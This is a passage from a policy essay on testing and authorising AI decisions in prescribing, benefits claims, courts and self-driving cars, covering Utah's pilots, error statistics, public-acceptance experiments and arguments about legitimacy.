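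Even so, 98 per cent may be the wrong target. Doctors often disagree with each other, and a second human doctor might fail the same test. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI "as often as they agree with each other". That is a better comparison because it measures the AI against the disagreement between doctors that patients already face. For a proper test, the state would have to publish both agreement rates, their confidence intervals and an equivalence margin. The first reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

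Any number of doctors could agree with the AI and still be wrong, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's kidney disease, the doctor might approve the same dangerous prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record might contain but the dispensing record would not, such as recent blood tests, a new diagnosis, or a hospital's decision to stop the medicine.

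Disagreement doesn't prove the AI wrong either. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches preferred the AI's performance in 36.1 per cent of them.

### Which doctor is the baseline?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the programme only after patients could use it. The members wrote that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

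The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the programme already met the normal standard of care because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. This answered the immediate worry about safety but not the board's objection to the later phases.

The board described a doctor who reassesses the patient at every renewal. But in a memorandum written two weeks later, the state said that in practice a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests, with little review of each patient's recent tests. Most states also let pharmacists give emergency refills without reaching the prescriber. The state argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain full records would hold its AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill don't meet.

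The same dispute arises over whether to compare self-driving cars with a careful driver or an average one. The state's baseline is the right one for predicting whether patients will be better or worse off, because it is what they would otherwise get, which for some may be no renewal at all. But the board's baseline is the right one for deciding what medicine should aim at, since a programme that only ever matched hurried doctors would make their habits permanent. Britain's Act imposes both aims, and Utah could do the same.

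The memorandum also acknowledged that a pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It recommended that the company encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or speak to a doctor. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for blood thinners. The office wanted the company to delete a clause in its terms of service saying that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

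Flecainide has since come off the list, and the board now has a working group that meets the state's AI office. Seven months after the launch, the programme was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Even if the first two phases finish with no serious harm in 1,250 cases, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 2.4 per 1,000, by the rule of three.

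In the later phases, the AI will decide by itself, but a Doctronic doctor's name will still be on the prescription (Drug Topics, 2026). Naming a doctor gives patients someone to hold liable, but it could also make the doctor a moral crumple zone unless the company that profits from the system bears most of the cost of its mistakes.

### Do doctors check every acne prescription?

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe treatment for it. News reports differed on the doctors' role. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described prescriptions "without direct human oversight", while WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) said doctors must still review every case.

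According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, two independent doctors must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy in the first stage. If they agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and it never misses a condition that should have stopped it, the company can apply to move to a second stage, with weekly reviews of prescriptions already sent. In the final stage, doctors review a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent. TechSpot reports that the first stage covers 100 prescriptions and the second covers the next 400 patients.

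If doctors disagreed with the AI on five of the hundred cases, it would pass with exactly 95 per cent, but the sample is so small that the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 11 per cent. The low stakes make this more acceptable. The AI can choose only from eight treatments for the skin, whose side effects are mostly irritation and dryness, and it is not allowed to treat children, pregnant women or severe cases. Utah says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, so acne cream is a reasonable place to start.

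### A diagnosis that no clinician reads

An eye test shows one way to avoid the problem with agreement. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the pictures.

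The ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind this decision the same year. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites and could analyse the results of 819. They compared the AI's results with specialists' grades rather than local doctors' judgements. The specialists worked at an independent reading centre and graded more detailed images of the same eyes. The AI detected 87.2 per cent of the people whose disease was more than mild, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent that the researchers had set beforehand.

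The AI still missed about one in eight people who needed a specialist. The confidence interval for its detection rate ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true rate may have been below the 85 per cent target. But the trial compared the AI with something close to the truth, which the Utah reviews don't do. It also didn't need a human baseline, although one would have helped to show whether patients benefited. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and without the AI they might not be tested at all.

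Petrie's agency could copy this design by having tribunal judges, in the role of the reading centre, decide a sample of claims afresh. That would cost far more per case than asking officials whether the AI's score looks right, but it could reveal mistakes that the officials and the AI share.

### When one mistake becomes a thousand

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, so that one wrong decision doesn't make the next more likely. This is roughly true of 1,000 different doctors but often false of an AI, because the same model makes every decision.

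Suppose officials decide 1,000 claims a day and get one in 100 wrong. They make about ten mistakes a day, and almost never more than 25. An AI might average the same error rate by making no mistakes on 99 days out of 100 and getting every claim wrong on the other day, after a faulty update. In a 30-day trial, it would have a 74 per cent chance of showing no errors. The agency would then count 30,000 cases without an error and conclude from the rule of three that the error rate was below 0.01 per cent, when it was actually 1 per cent.

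Real faults are usually narrower: an AI might mishandle one drug, one kind of junction or one pattern of illness. If 250 test patients take only 25 different drugs, and the AI treats everyone on the same drug in the same way, the trial is closer to 25 independent tests than to 250. The upper limit on the share of drugs it gets wrong is then about 12 per cent rather than 1.2 per cent.

Occasional checks can also miss such faults after launch. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, objects that in programmes like Utah's, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". If a fault affected 20 of the 1,000 renewals that an AI issued in a month, a random 5 per cent sample would miss all 20 more than a third of the time, and a 10 per cent sample about one time in eight. Reviewers would do better to sample more heavily from risky drugs and from patients with unusual circumstances.

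An average doesn't show whether mistakes are scattered or concentrated, which matters a great deal to the people affected. A tribunal can hear ten wrongful refusals spread across a city as separate appeals, but a thousand in one day would overwhelm it, and people like Petrie would lose their homes while they waited. The agency should therefore count software versions and types of claimant as well as claims, and release each update to a small share of cases first. It also needs enough trained officials to take over when something goes wrong. Utah has a similar rule for its acne programme. After a critical failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to checking every prescription.

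## When people accept AI decisions, and what acceptance shows

Passing tests like these doesn't guarantee that people will accept an AI, and they may accept one that has passed no test. People accept a decision when they approve of it or comply with it, but their acceptance is warranted only if they have good reason for it. Opinion polls and compliance figures measure acceptance but can't show whether it is warranted.

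In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human judge's, but the difference vanished if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even when the review was minimal. A minimal review does little to catch mistakes, so participants who accepted these decisions had little reason to think mistakes would be caught. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

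The reverse also happens. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) described a computer that decides whether an injured child should have risky surgery. They told participants that doctors' decisions succeed 75 per cent of the time on average. They told some participants that the computer had the same success rate, and others that its rate was 95 per cent. The higher rate made no significant difference to how acceptable participants found letting the computer decide. If the 95 per cent figure were true, the child's parents would have a strong reason to accept the computer's decision.

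### What people dislike about machines deciding

Bigman and Gray ran nine studies, mostly with North Americans they recruited online. In most of them, each participant read about either a machine or a person making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that decider to make it. These are some of the average ratings:

| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
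| Whether to grant parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| A drone strike that killed four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Risky surgery, after which the child died | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovered | 2.71 | 3.43 |

The computer that saved the child scored slightly lower than the doctor whose patient died, but the ratings come from separate experiments with somewhat different wording.

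Participants seemed to object partly to the machine's lack of a mind. In the parole study, they rated the human committee's capacity for feelings such as fear and compassion at 3.70 out of 5 and the computer's at 1.20. This fits Susienka's view that a judge should be able to feel the weight of a sentence. But when Bigman and Gray gave the computer an expressive voice and a speech about its emotions, its permissibility rating hardly changed. The speech may just have been unconvincing, since participants still rated the computer's capacity for feeling below 2.

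The aversion was weaker when people had to choose between a doctor and a computer. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. That share rose to 72 per cent when the computer succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the doctor still 75 per cent. An agency may therefore persuade many more people by publishing its AI's error rate beside its officials' error rate than by publishing the AI's alone.

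For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues wrote dozens of scenarios and randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to read about either a human or a machine taking the same action. In one scenario, which Hidalgo describes in *Trusting machines versus humans*, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and runs over a pedestrian. Participants judged the swerve more harmful and less moral when the car was driving itself than when a human was driving. They also condemned a machine that tried and failed to evacuate a town before a tsunami, but thought well of a human who did the same.

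Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, people would accept an AI's decisions less readily than those of Joan Petrie's benefits officials, even if both had the same error rate, because people forgive an official who meant well.

But participants judged humans slightly more harshly than machines for unfair acts, such as biased hiring or plagiarising song lyrics. This is a reason not to use public approval as a test for value bias. If people resent discrimination less when software does it, a discriminatory AI could keep their approval longer than a discriminatory official would.

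All these participants reacted to short stories, and such results can be hard to replicate. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which people had blamed humans for diverting a runaway train and robots for not diverting it. They asked the same questions but found only a slight difference, which could have been due to chance.

However, the general aversion has persisted since 2018, even as the machines have changed. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants and again found significant aversion to AI moral advisers. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) used real answers from language models. People preferred the models' moral assessments to human ones, but were less likely to agree with an assessment if they believed a machine had produced it.

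### A hearing before a robot judge

Better procedure might make AI decisions more acceptable. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave each of 1,710 Americans one of three stories, in which a man unsuccessfully seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the judge reached the decision.

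Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and gave human judges 0.47 points more on average. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but chance could explain the difference between the two gaps.

In a second experiment, 5,086 people were given only the bail story. Replacing the human judge with an algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58 points. A hearing and a decision that people could understand each raised it by about 0.29. These improvements helped human and AI judges about equally, so an AI judge with both still scored lower than a human judge with both, but about as well as a human judge with neither.

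Many human decision-makers offer neither a hearing nor a proper explanation. An official with 90 seconds for Petrie's file can't hear her out or explain the score properly, whereas an AI could spend an hour asking about her bad days. The comparison would change again if the agency gave its officials an hour too.

Chen and colleagues also found that participants' doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than any feeling that John had no voice or that the judge didn't understand him. Every story had described the judge as highly competent, so participants apparently didn't believe that description. If they are worried about accuracy, good evidence of it should narrow the gap. However, this analysis was exploratory, and people who already think a procedure is unfair may rate it as inaccurate for that reason.

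Henning and Langenbach (2024, revised 2025) obtained a more favourable result for AI in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*. In their experiments with 4,250 people on three kinds of public decision, reasons specific to the individual's case helped automated decisions more than human ones and largely closed the gap. The 2022 experiments had instead offered a flowchart that anyone could follow, with no reasons specific to John. Petrie might also care less about how the scoring works than about why she got 10 points.

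In all these experiments, participants judged decisions about strangers, such as benefit awards and prison sentences, that did not affect their own lives. Most were also rating a hypothetical algorithm. The results are good evidence of how the public might react to news of a court where AI decides cases, but weaker evidence of how defendants would feel in one.

### What 84 people took "careful and competent" to mean

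Americans now have real self-driving cars to judge, and their opinions have worsened. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) report in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars declined over those six years, while comfort with automated trains grew. Waymo was building up its safety record during the same period. But the survey asked about full automation, meaning vehicles that could drive themselves anywhere, which Waymo's can't, so someone could trust Waymo in Phoenix and still reasonably dislike the idea of full automation.

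Many people also don't know how dangerous human driving is. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey in which 92 per cent of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. Their average guess was less than half the true number.

The British government has asked people about self-driving cars after giving them the facts. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed whether "careful and competent" human drivers were the right benchmark for self-driving cars.

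Participants took "careful and competent" to describe behaviour and seldom connected it with crash rates. To them, a careful and competent driver anticipates hazards, leaves space, stays calm and suits the speed to the road. One group compared this to how a driving instructor drives. Some people in Leicester wanted to add "considerate", and some in Stirling wanted the phrase to mention experience, since a 17-year-old who has just passed the test might count as careful and competent. Rural drivers expected a self-driving car to cope with horses and farm machinery.

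They disagreed about how many drivers meet the standard. Most drivers thought the majority do, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. In Stirling, one participant said half of all drivers do, while others thought the phrase should mean the best 5 per cent.

| Is "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark? | Before the workshops | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38% | 73% |
| Not sure | 45% | 17% |
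| No | 17% | 11% |

People accepted the benchmark of careful and competent driving only once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. A graph showed this by placing it at the top of a scale.

This acceptance has a better basis than a first reaction in a poll, because participants had learned relevant facts and heard objections. But the graph may have led them to expect too high a standard. The researchers' recommended criteria equate the benchmark with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes the benchmark phrase as the legal test for whether a human is driving safely, which suggests a standard that every motorist should meet. If regulators apply it in that ordinary sense, participants will have approved a stricter standard than the one the public gets.

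They also approved of a standard rather than a particular car. Many of the drivers said they would wait for safety data before trying an automated bus. The sample was too small and unrepresentative to show public opinion in the country.

Of the 84 people, 35 said they would trust independent certification most, and 16 chose real-world safety results. They didn't want manufacturers to assess themselves, and some feared that companies would let standards slip once the public depended on the technology. People who can't analyse crash data can reasonably rely on a certifier if the certifier has analysed it. A certificate based only on a good result in a driving test would give them much less reason for confidence.

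### Good results and the authority to decide

Suppose a hacker secretly replaces the benefits agency's software with a version that makes half as many mistakes. Fewer claimants would lose money they are owed, but if the new software refused Petrie's claim, she would have no reason to treat the refusal as binding, because nobody gave the hacker authority over her claim.

The example supports the view that public decisions need legitimacy as well as good results. On this view, legitimacy gives people a reason to abide by a decision they think is mistaken. A low average error rate isn't enough to give that reason to someone who believes her own case was decided wrongly. The decision-maker must also have legal authorisation, publish its reasons, and let people appeal to someone who can change the result.

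Legal philosophers defended parts of this view long before AI. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia discuss Lon Fuller, who thought adjudication is distinctive because the people affected can take part by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron adds that legal procedure treats people "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". If a machine can't respond to reasons, a hearing before it is a sham. Petrie's agency could partly test whether its AI responds to reasons by giving it the same claim with and without a good argument and seeing whether the score changes.

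Christoph Winter compares AI judges with human judges on equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. Independence also matters in a benefits office, though it is easy to overlook there. A minister who wanted fewer successful claims before an election would have to pressure thousands of officials, some of whom might refuse or tell a newspaper. If an AI decided the claims, a small change to the software might be enough. Authorisation therefore has to cover who may alter the system as well as who may use it.

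*Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* (Lopes, 2025) argues that bias in AI judges and bias in human judges are not equally troubling, because AI challenges procedural fairness in ways that human judging does not. This is an objection to a frequent defence of AI judges, that human judges are biased too. The objection is strong when nobody can find out how the software reached its result, but much weaker when the official who would otherwise decide can't explain why he gave 10 points either.

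On the opposing view, better outcomes can justify using an AI before public opinion catches up. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 5 per cent of qualified claimants and the AI would wrongly refuse 3 per cent. If 10,000 qualified people apply each month, waiting two years for public opinion to change means 4,800 extra wrongful refusals. The experiments also give reasons to discount some of the opposition, since people may excuse a human's mistake but condemn the same mistake by a machine. Requiring public approval would then let that double standard affect whether claimants can pay their rent. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Chen and colleagues quote, asks only whether AI judges are "at least as fair as human judges".

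These views conflict less than they seem to, because authorisation doesn't require a favourable poll. Parliaments often pass laws that voters dislike or haven't thought about. Britain's Parliament legislated for self-driving cars in 2024, two years before the workshops explored what the public thought the safety standard meant. Good evidence about outcomes can justify lawmakers in acting before the public agrees. An agency still needs lawmakers to act first, however good the evidence, because it would otherwise be judging its own results and using them to claim a power.

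This position is hardest to defend when a legislature delays while people suffer. But lawmakers can grant limited permission quickly, as Utah did for prescriptions. Until they do, an agency can use the AI to find wrongful refusals for officials to reconsider.

Public opinion still matters after authorisation. Claimants may report harms that nobody thought to measure. Chen and colleagues also cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair, so claimants might give worse evidence to an AI they distrust, and its decisions might then be worse. But an agency that sees acceptance merely as a way to secure compliance will be tempted to do as little as possible to win it, and the human-washing experiments suggest that adding a token reviewer would be enough.

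### Who may decide for "society"?

An average approval rating can hide the doubts of the people who are least convinced. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. A court that relied on the average would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had closed the gap for everyone.

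Majorities may also approve of risks that fall on others. Most taxpayers will never claim a disability benefit, and few claimants have a condition like Petrie's. A poll showing 80 per cent support for the benefits AI would be little evidence that the people the AI wrongly refuses have reason to accept it. A legislature has the best claim to settle the question, because it can hear from all sides and voters can remove its members. But it should have to consult the claimants most at risk, and it shouldn't be able to vote away their right to equal treatment or an appeal.

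Countries needn't all agree on when to accept AI decisions as equal to human ones. The EU and Britain already have opposite default rules for automated decisions, and each can learn from the other's results. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that moral judgements vary with time and culture, so the results of their American experiments don't represent other countries.

Letting each country decide which AI decisions to accept works badly when those decisions affect people outside it. A parliament that authorises an autonomous weapon allows it to choose targets among people who have no vote there. A domestic majority, however large, can't consent for them, so the case for international rules is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for AI decisions on benefit claims.

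Within a country, a right to opt out can spare some people from accepting a system they distrust, provided that the human alternative isn't much slower. But opt-outs settle disagreements only about decisions that mainly affect the person choosing. They work less well on the roads, because the right to refuse a ride in a self-driving car doesn't help a cyclist who has to share the street with one.

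A reversible trial can help when opting out is impossible, since people who disagree about an AI may still agree on what would count as failure. Experience may also change their minds. The workshop participants expected to want less evidence about self-driving cars as the cars became familiar, as passengers now board planes without studying accident figures. That trust is warranted if regulators keep checking the safety record, but acceptance is not evidence that a system is safe if people have merely stopped noticing the risk.

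Trials are also harder to reverse for the people in them than for the agency, which can switch off the software but can't undo an eviction. The agency could make its trial fairer by continuing to pay existing claimants until their appeals end. Lawmakers could also make the AI's authority expire unless they vote to renew it. People who want to keep using the AI would then have to produce the evidence for doing so.
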